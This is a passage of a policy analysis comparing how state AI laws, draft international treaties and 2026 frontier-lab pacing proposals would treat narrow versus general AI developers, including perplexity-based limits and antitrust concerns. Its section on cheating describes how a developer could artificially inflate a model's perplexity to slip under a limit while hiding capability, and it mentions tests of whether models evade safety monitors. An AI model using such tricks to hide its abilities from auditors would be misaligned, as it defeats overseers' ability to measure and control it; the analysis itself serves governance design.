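Suppose the Conglomerate also has a protein model that took 2×10^24 FLOP, the same as the Drug designer's. If a safety agreement covers everything a frontier company does, the Conglomerate's model would be inspected but the Drug designer's identical model would not. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, and it would disadvantage the Conglomerate in a field where it may be doing useful work.

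Leaving out all of the Conglomerate's narrow projects would cover too little. The protein team may share chips and training methods with the general team, and the company could quickly connect the two models. SB 53 addresses part of this problem. Its main duties apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover the protein model. But if the protein team uses the general model in its research, the Conglomerate has to consider catastrophic risks from that internal use.

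A sensible rule for a company that builds both general and narrow models would require one report covering all its large training runs, including narrow ones, and any links between its models. The full safety duties would apply to its general models and to any narrow models that work with them. An unconnected protein model would have the same duties as the Drug designer's model, except that it would also be listed in the report.

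### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and splitting a firm

Any threshold based on size gives companies a reason to split up. A company that spends $2.4 billion on general AI could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each, and none would reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience of disregarding such arrangements, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that bad-faith splits would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

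SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in its revenue test. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A company therefore can't avoid the test by moving a general model into a subsidiary with no sales, because the parent's revenue still counts. The rule can also combine the revenue of unrelated businesses. If an investment fund controls ten unrelated companies with sales of $60 million each, any one of them that trained a frontier model would be a large developer, because their combined sales are $600 million.

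The federal draft's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or is under common control that way. Read literally, it would miss the simplest case, a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

California counts revenue across affiliates, but not compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and hands it to a sister company, which trains it with another 9×10^25. The model has now taken 1.8×10^26 FLOP, which makes it a frontier model. But neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26 itself, so on a literal reading there may be no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the parent used all the compute if it bought the chips and directed the work. New York and Illinois handle this better because they define a "person" to include joint ventures and any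 group acting in concert. Drafters can remove the doubt by counting compute across affiliates, as California does with revenue.

Joint ventures raise a similar problem. If the General lab and the Conglomerate each own half of a new company, it may be unclear whether either controls it, because SB 53 does not define control. If neither does, neither is an affiliate of the venture, which would have only the lighter duties if it had no sales. The New York and Illinois wording should also help here, and both states require large developers to disclose their major owners. An agreement could go further and count all of a venture's compute and spending towards each partner that owns, say, at least a quarter of it.

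Now suppose the Conglomerate moves its protein research into a separate company with yearly sales of $100 million. Under SB 53, the effects depend on who controls the new company:

| | Protein work stays inside | Controlled subsidiary | Independent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate's status | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Duties for the protein model | None | None | None |
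| Protein team's use of the Conglomerate's general model | Internal use, which the Conglomerate must assess | Unclear | Use by an outside customer |
| If the protein team later trains its own general model above 10^26 FLOP | Full duties | Full duties, because group revenue counts | Lighter duties until its own group's revenue passes $500 million |

At first the move changes very little, because the protein model was never a frontier model and $100 million is a tiny fraction of the Conglomerate's $400 billion. The effect is less certain if a subsidiary keeps using the general model. SB 53 does not define "internal use" or specify whether an affiliate counts as a "third party", so the Conglomerate could argue that the subsidiary's experiments no longer belong in its internal risk assessments. Drafters should treat use by any affiliate as internal.

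## International agreements that restrict general AI and exempt narrow uses

The state laws in the last section mostly make developers write plans and report incidents. Several draft international agreements would forbid training above a certain size, so wrongly including a narrow developer could stop it from building its next product. The most detailed draft, by Scher and colleagues, combines size limits for every kind of model with exemptions for activities that seem safe.

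No government is close to adopting this draft. Scher and colleagues still wrote in the July 2026 conference version of their paper that the political will does not exist. But the draft explains who needs whose permission in more detail than most proposals do, so it is useful to anyone writing a smaller agreement.

### Size limits for every model

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ban on post-training would start at 10^23 FLOP and include further training of any model that predates the agreement.

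Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their main ban slightly below the training compute of strong models from August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10^24 FLOP. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The limits apply to narrow and general models alike.

Existing models could stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24, and anyone could download many of them, so governments could not recall them. The General lab could therefore keep selling its current model but could not train a successor of that size. The table shows what would happen if each of the five developers repeated its training under the agreement.

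| Developer | Size of its training run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General lab | 500 times the ban | Illegal |
| Conglomerate | 300 times the ban | Illegal |
| Drug designer | Twice the ban | Illegal without an exemption |
| Robot maker | 5 times the monitoring threshold | Needs approval |
| Legal-assistant firm | Half the monitoring threshold | Needs no approval |

The legal-assistant firm, whose product runs on a general model, is the only developer that doesn't need permission, while the maker of a protein model faces a ban. This is more reasonable than it looks because the legal-assistant firm adds little to a model that already exists. A new training run of 2×10^24 FLOP could produce almost any kind of model, and an inspector cannot tell which from the amount of compute.

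The draft does not specify whether compute from successive post-training runs is added together, so a firm could train the same model twelve times at 9×10^21 FLOP per run and exceed the ban's 10^23 FLOP threshold in total without ever needing approval.

### Presuming the worst about a breach

Article II also requires the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. An unauthorised protein model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP would count as such an attempt, and the draft does not say whether the developer could disprove the assumption.

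As a last resort, Article XII lets states sabotage or destroy AI hardware when they have credible evidence of illegal activities aimed at superintelligence, and states can rely on the presumption to establish that aim. The action must still be necessary and proportionate, which should protect a company whose model is obviously harmless.

The presumption is reasonable because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could prove that a half-trained model would become capable of that. Still, a developer should be able to rebut the presumption by stopping the run and handing over the model, code and data. Other states would lose very little by waiting while the chips were idle and inspectors were on site.

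### Who grants an exemption

One paragraph of Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of specialists, exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, which the Drug designer needs. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption can create a presumption of approval, which would help the Robot maker.

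The paragraph covers activities and does not require the model to be narrow. A hospital chatbot trained on most of the public web with 5×10^25 FLOP counts as medical technology, even though it is also a general model. The Director-General would presumably refuse to exempt it, but the clause would be tighter if it limited exemptions to models without broad abilities.

Under the draft, the technical body "may" grant exemptions, so nobody has a right to one. The draft sets no deadline for a decision and gives companies no right of appeal, although a government could raise a dispute on a company's behalf. The United States and China, initially the only members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. A Swiss drug company could therefore lose its exemption because either government objected, perhaps to protect a competitor at home.

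Permission could also become harder to get over time. The Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. Longer changes need the council's agreement. If training keeps getting three times as efficient each year, the ban's threshold would have to fall to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP after three years to keep out the same models. The robot maker's 5×10^22 FLOP would then exceed it. The agreement restricts research partly to slow these efficiency gains.

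Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all the training code and data. The body's inspectors work under supervision and cannot take storage devices away, and the developer logs their access. The body may deny the run if the developer refuses access. But Article X requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. The safeguards would therefore not keep trade secrets from those two governments, whose companies may be the developer's strongest competitors.

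The draft does not clearly free exempt projects from these disclosures, or from the rule that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. If the robot maker invented a new training method, it would have to get the method listed before using it, even if the run itself had a presumption of approval.

The agreement depends partly on honest reporting. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take four years to repeat the Drug designer's training run but only about five weeks to repeat the Robot maker's. Inspectors would probably notice the Drug designer's hardware, but the Robot maker could train its model on unmonitored chips.

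### Separating narrow research from restricted research

Article VIII also restricts research, because limits on training size would not stop people from finding ways to train better models with less computation. This includes work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. The technical body would classify each activity as "Controlled", which means it is monitored, or "Banned", which also makes it illegal to fund, teach or publish the work.

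These rules exempt research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. That condition is hard to apply because methods spread from one field to another. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly for machine translation, and it later spread to general language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the required computation about sevenfold. If a translation team developed a comparable method under this agreement, its project could become restricted research once the method worked.

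Suppose the Drug designer finds a way to train protein models with a third of the computation. Whether it may publish the method depends on whether the method also works for language models. The company may not know, and testing this could itself be restricted research. It would need to ask the technical body, whose research division interprets the boundary of restricted research and can change it.

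Restrictions on designing more efficient AI chips would also apply to developers of narrow AI, even a robot maker that wanted the chip for a robot that only lifts boxes. Article IX would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in neighbouring fields and place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

The definition of AI adds to the uncertainty. It covers computer systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is "possibly too broad", since it could include spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad so that nobody could avoid the restrictions by inventing a kind of AI that is not machine learning. The breadth hardly matters for the training limits, because training a spellchecker takes far less than 10^22 FLOP. It matters more for research, where there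 is no minimum size and someone improving image recognition might reasonably be unsure whether they need permission.

### Two treaties without a narrow exemption

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed banning the training, possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. Under this ban, the General lab would have to switch off its current model, the Legal-assistant firm would lose the model its product runs on, and the Drug designer would have to delete its protein model.

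The treaty separately bans human-level AI, defined as AI that is not confined to a narrow domain, regardless of its size. This ban therefore doesn't cover narrow systems, but the compute cap still applies to them. States may add their own rules for particular uses, as long as they keep to the treaty's limits. Miotti also includes an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world, but the article only commits states to collaborate in good faith and doesn't specify an amount or who would pay.

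A conditional treaty would pause only the models that fail an inspection. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold. They found that earlier proposals set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Above the threshold, public evaluators would examine a model's internals during development, and they would have to be convinced that it posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. If they found such a risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

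Scholefield and colleagues list no exemption for narrow AI and explicitly decline to exempt an international research institute. Their proposal may not need a narrow AI exemption, because a narrow model that cannot do anything dangerous should pass an audit. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the Drug designer would pay for an audit and carry on. This seems fairer than having to win an exemption before anybody has seen the model. But evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so a cautious institute could remain unconvinced about a harmless one. Protein models should at least be easier to test than chat models, which accept almost any request.

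### Aguirre's three properties

Other drafters look at more than breadth. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties:

- Autonomy: the system can carry out many-step tasks without much human supervision, or someone can easily make it do so.
- Generality: it has a wide scope, can learn new tasks and does things for which nobody specifically trained it.
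- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A developer's duties increase with the number of properties in which its system is strong. If the system is strong in one property, the developer has no duties before training but may need a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough) before release. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training and later pass independent audits. If it is strong in all three, the government must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Training any model, including a narrow one, with more than 10^27 FLOP is forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap.

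Aguirre counts AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent. If AlphaFold is not autonomous, each system is strong in only one property, so they fall into the same tier. This makes sense if the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, though it may surprise a drafter who starts from the general-narrow divide. Some of the classifications are harder to defend. For example, Aguirre lists MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, as strongly general, but the European Commission's guidelines treat models that only play games as narrow.

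The table assumes that the two general developers' models can work through long tasks on their own, as leading models now do.

| Developer | Miotti's compute cap | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|
| General lab and Conglomerate | Training and use illegal | All three: plan needs approval before training |
| Drug designer | Training and use illegal | Intelligence only: no duties before training |
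| Robot maker | Regulated | Autonomy, perhaps intelligence: registration at most |
| Legal-assistant firm | Use of the underlying model illegal | Probably the same as the General lab |

The result for the Legal-assistant firm differs so much from its result under the agreement by Scher and colleagues partly because of how Aguirre counts computation. A post-trained model's total includes the original training, so the total for the firm's model is just over 5×10^26 FLOP. A distilled model's total includes that of the larger model that supplied its training material, which closes a gap in the European rules.

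Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. A developer can avoid this strict liability by showing that its system is narrow, meaning designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. An agency or an accredited auditor must approve the safety case. Small models need only a credible estimate showing that their computation is below a limit, which is at most a tenth of the caps. The Drug designer's developer could probably use that route without having to argue about what "narrow" means.

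The three-property test reflects danger better than size does, but developers could dispute whether a system has each property. Autonomy will probably cause the most disputes, because a customer can connect a passive model to tools after its release. Aguirre's phrase about systems that someone can "easily" make autonomous covers this in principle, but regulators would need to decide how much work counts as easy.

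### An international project that shares its profits

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, combines a safety agreement with a revenue-sharing scheme. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments once jointly ran communication satellites.

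Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project only with approval and with checks that it was not becoming able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. An exemption for narrow models would be largely unnecessary, since even an enormous weather model would pass these checks. The checks would also rightly exclude a narrow model built to do AI research. None of the five developers reaches 10^27 FLOP.

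The United States would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders would own 15% between them, and other members and investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained AI above 10^27 FLOP without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population.

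If the project paid out $100 billion in a year, and 150 countries with a combined 6 billion people qualified, each country would get about $33 million plus 83 cents per inhabitant. A country of 50 million people would receive $75 million, or $1.50 per person. That is a weak incentive to give up frontier training, so access to the project's models and to AI-related trade would probably matter more. The Drug designer and the Robot maker would pay nothing, because only the project's own profits are shared.

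The United States might have more control than Forethought intends. Approving an outside training run is not listed as a major decision, so it needs only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left those shares out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The note's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text at the end omits this.

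### What the chemical weapons treaty does differently

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1993, addresses a similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial materials. It defines the weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

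Three lists, called schedules, then set the duties to declare chemicals and accept inspections. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is on Schedule 1, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas, is on Schedule 2, and plants that handle more than a tonne a year must declare it. Phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics, is on Schedule 3, and the threshold for declaring it is 30 tonnes a year. Chlorine is not on any of the lists, but a bomb filled with it is still a chemical weapon.

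Scher and colleagues use the convention as a precedent for inspections, declarations and resolving disputes, but not for deciding what their agreement covers. The convention allows an ink factory to use its chemicals from the start if it has a believable need for them, while their agreement would require the Drug designer to get permission first.

A developer's purpose would be a poor main test for which AI to restrict. Chemical weapons are made deliberately, but Scher and colleagues fear that a lab could create superintelligence while sincerely trying to build something useful. Diversion would also be harder to detect with AI, because a company can copy a model and retrain it without anything going missing, whereas diverting tonnes of a chemical leaves a shortfall in a factory's records.

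The schedules are more worth copying. An AI agreement could list types of narrow model and set a limit for each. Developers of models that predict protein structures and learn only from biological data might have to declare them up to 10^25 FLOP and get approval above that. Any of these models that could help someone make a pathogen would go on a stricter list. A drug designer would know which rules applied before it bought any chips. The United States and China could still veto changes to the lists, but they would find it harder to single out one foreign company.

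### Arguments over exempting narrow AI

The most serious argument against exemptions is that a data centre allowed to train narrow models could also train general ones. Scher and colleagues would let data centres keep running existing models. One way to stop them from training new ones is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections. But a centre with permission to train narrow models has to keep its fast cables. If it can train a narrow model with 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, it could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit on general models in six days.

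Inspectors could stay at these centres permanently and rerun some of the declared work to check that it was genuine. That would catch a company that cheated, but it would not stop a government that decided to leave the agreement and seize the building. The draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production but does not cap the total capacity for exempt training. It should include such a cap, even if some drug companies then have to wait for capacity.

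Exemptions also make violations harder to prove. If every run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, an inspector only has to establish a run's size, but with exemptions the inspector also has to find out what the model is learning. This objection is weaker, because the agreement already requires staff to read the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Few runs would also be exempt at first, since the largest known biology models only just reach the ban's threshold.

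However, restricting narrow models can delay useful products while doing little to prevent superintelligence. If a protein model would lead to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay to get permission would result in 5,000 deaths. But if allowing such models without permission added even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the expected loss would be about 8,000 lives. Whether requiring permission saves lives on balance depends on that tiny probability, which nobody can estimate precisely.

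The delay is easier to fix. An agreement could give the technical body 60 days to refuse a listed kind of narrow model and let training begin if it had not answered. Scher and colleagues would probably object that no run above the ban's threshold should ever begin without explicit approval, but inspectors would already be on site and could order a pause if the training data included anything besides proteins.

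## Agreements among the leading laboratories

AI companies could also limit themselves without waiting for a treaty. The largest laboratories have already joined several voluntary arrangements, and in the autumn of 2026 some of their leaders proposed agreeing on when to slow down. Such a pact binds only the companies that sign it, so a drafter who wants to add a company later must persuade it to sign.

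### Who belongs to the existing arrangements

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and take part in joint projects. The founders defined frontier models as large models that can do a wide variety of tasks and exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. The requirement for a wide variety of tasks excludes developers that make only protein or weather models. The requirement to exceed existing models is odd because, read literally, it covers only a model more capable than all others, and the four founders could not all have had such a model at the same time.

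The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, have a more workable definition. They cover highly capable general-purpose AI that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

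The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Magic, which builds AI for programming, comes closest to being a specialist. None of the twenty signatories mainly designs drugs or makes robots.

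A company's signature doesn't bring all its models under the commitments. Google signed, but the commitments don't cover AlphaFold unless it counts as general-purpose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies it. A signatory can also fall so far behind that none of its models meet the definition, and in practice the commitments then no longer apply to it. Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

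The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably means it is unenforceable. Basu does not list Microsoft or Amazon, both members of the Forum, among the signatories.

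Of the five invented developers, only the General lab and the Conglomerate would qualify for the Forum or have a model that the Seoul commitments cover.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

The newer proposals differ in what kind of AI development they would slow down. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement concerns automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A limit on that activity could cover a narrow model that only improved training methods, but it would not cover a broad chat model that nobody used for AI research.

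According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for their own AI research. This would affect only companies with such models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three measures that outsiders could follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power.

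OpenAI's proposals concern the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September about triggers that all labs would share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argued for perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Developers would promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

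In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader principle. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

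The proposed limit on AI ability "relative to people" makes sense only if it refers to broad ability, which leaves out narrow systems however good they are. If the limit applied task by task, some narrow systems would already exceed it. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, and chess programs passed the world champion in the 1990s.

Altman and Brockman wrote that "every frontier lab" should be willing to put human control ahead of building superintelligence. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is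 too harsh on the principle, but it is a fair description of the text until someone specifies a numerical limit.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To score it, a tester takes text the model has not seen, finds the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and removes the minus sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pre-training loss. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity. Lower is better. For a text of only two tokens:

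| Model | Probabilities given to the actual tokens | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% and 25% | (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04 | 2.8 |
| B | 80% and 50% | (0.22 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.46 | 1.6 |

Model A is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens, and Model B among 1.6.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that first produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

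These differences look small. When the score falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises from 37% to 47%. At 0.69 it would be 50%. No theory predicts which abilities appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts.

### Developers that a text measure misses

A perplexity limit bans models whose perplexity is too low. A model that cannot predict text at all has high perplexity and is therefore allowed, whatever else it can do.

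The Drug designer could train a far more powerful protein model without coming near the limit. Some protein models predict sequences one amino acid at a time, so a tester could calculate their perplexity. But a model that guessed evenly among the 20 common amino acids would have a log-perplexity of 3.0, and even good protein models stay well above 0.76, because evolution has left many positions in a protein free to vary. These scores are not comparable with those of a model that predicts source code, so a limit for protein models would need its own scale.

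The same goes for a model that turns camera images into robot movements.

| Developer | Would a perplexity limit restrict its model? |
|---|---|
| General lab | Yes |
| Conglomerate | Yes |
| Drug designer | No |
| Robot maker | No, unless it starts from a language model that the limit restricts |
| Legal-assistant firm | Only through the General lab, because the test applies before post-training |

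These are mostly the right results for a pact about superintelligence. The measure excludes narrow systems without anyone having to define "narrow", which avoids much of the argument over tests of breadth.

It can also miss general developers, which is more serious. The score measures the model after pre-training, so it leaves out everything the developer adds by reinforcement learning. A developer might also switch to a training method other than predicting the next token, and its model could then be as capable as a covered one but have no comparable score.

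Even two ordinary language models are hard to compare. Suppose both predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 50, but one company's software splits the passage into 50 tokens and the other's into 40. The first model's loss is then 1.0 per token and the second's is 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a competent third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test data.

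### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the loss curve for Anthropic's models and welcomed work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. And a limit on pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make progress.

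The evidence for the first drawback comes partly from OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan set them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale. Faisal reports these results:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

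A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so their losses are not comparable, and Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves.

Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit slightly better than GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. The scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, so the measure reflects progress in 2026 better than progress in the years before it.

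A perplexity limit could still slow AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, if the best models gain 10 points a year on the index, they would gain about 5 under a perplexity limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed models, and labs under a limit would presumably put more effort into the kinds of improvement it still allowed.

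Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would still not cover a protein model, which could answer almost none of the test questions. The third could cover a narrow system that was good only at AI research, which is the most important kind of narrow system for a pact about runaway progress to cover.

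Faisal also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models would fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. If one leading lab can work at the frontier with less compute than the states' threshold, other developers probably can too, and a pact that used that threshold to decide membership would miss them.

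### Cheating on the measure

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, but they give a simple example of how to defeat it. A very capable model could manage without the letter Z. If it assigned Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would satisfy any limit.

A developer could be more discreet. Suppose that one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer makes the model give those tokens a probability of *e*^−100, which is tiny but not zero. Each of these tokens adds about 100 to the total loss, so the average rises by about 0.1. A model that should have scored 0.76 now scores 0.86 and is otherwise unchanged.

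Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably notice this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might also train a suspect model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They expect some cases to remain unclear even then, for instance when a company changes how it splits text into tokens for reasons of its own. In his essay, Pachocki does not say who would settle such disputes. A pact among competitors needs an outside body to settle them, since each member has an interest in interpreting its own results favorably.

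### Developers just behind the frontier

Companies that nearly qualified for a pact among the leading laboratories can undermine it most easily. How much damage they can do depends on how far behind they are and how long the leaders hold back.

Suppose the leading labs stop improving their models for six months while others continue at the same speed, and the best developer outside the agreement starts three months behind. It catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. This probably exaggerates the danger, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' answers, and would slow down without new work to copy. The leaders also have stronger unreleased models. Still, a pause much longer than the followers' lag has to include the followers.

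A pause can even help outsiders and members that leave the agreement. Larsen and colleagues point out that if the agreement limited only perplexity, labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them. An outsider could obtain those methods through theft or a leak, and a member that left could use them to grow very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pre-training methods, which again requires the difficult task of distinguishing general research from narrow research.

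According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's unilateral pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and they argue that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks in late November. A company will accept a delay of a few weeks without an agreement that binds its competitors, but probably not a delay of a year.

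Perplexity is useful for tracking followers who publish their models, because anyone who downloads a base model can measure its score. Members could therefore monitor these developers without their permission. A pact could invite a developer to join once its model came within, say, 0.05 of the limit. OpenAI's scores fell by roughly 0.14 over about a year, and at that pace the margin would give about four months' warning. That is enough time to start talks, but hardly enough to finish them with a foreign company whose government may object.

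### Would such a pact be legal?

Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, and a joint promise to hold back products can look like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up markets as illegal without weighing their benefits. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other arrangements, including many technical standards.

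An agreement among labs can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Labs that say competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would do better to present a specific standard, such as a level of monitoring, and let any company that meets it go ahead.

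European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, although it allows exceptions where the benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of the benefits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, the labs would be colluding to make products safer rather than dirtier, but both agreements hold back technology that the companies could have built.

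Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt individually. Separate decisions are legally safer than a signed contract, but a court can still infer an agreement from them. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the distributors' matching responses. A court might draw a similar inference from public essays in which one lab invites the others to accept common limits.

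Widening a pact's membership might help it slow a race, because outsiders would find it harder to replace the output that members cut, but it would also worry a regulator more. Suppose the members supply 90% of a market and each cuts output by 10%. Outsiders would have to increase their own output by 90% to make up the difference. If the members supply 40%, outsiders would need to increase theirs by less than 7%.

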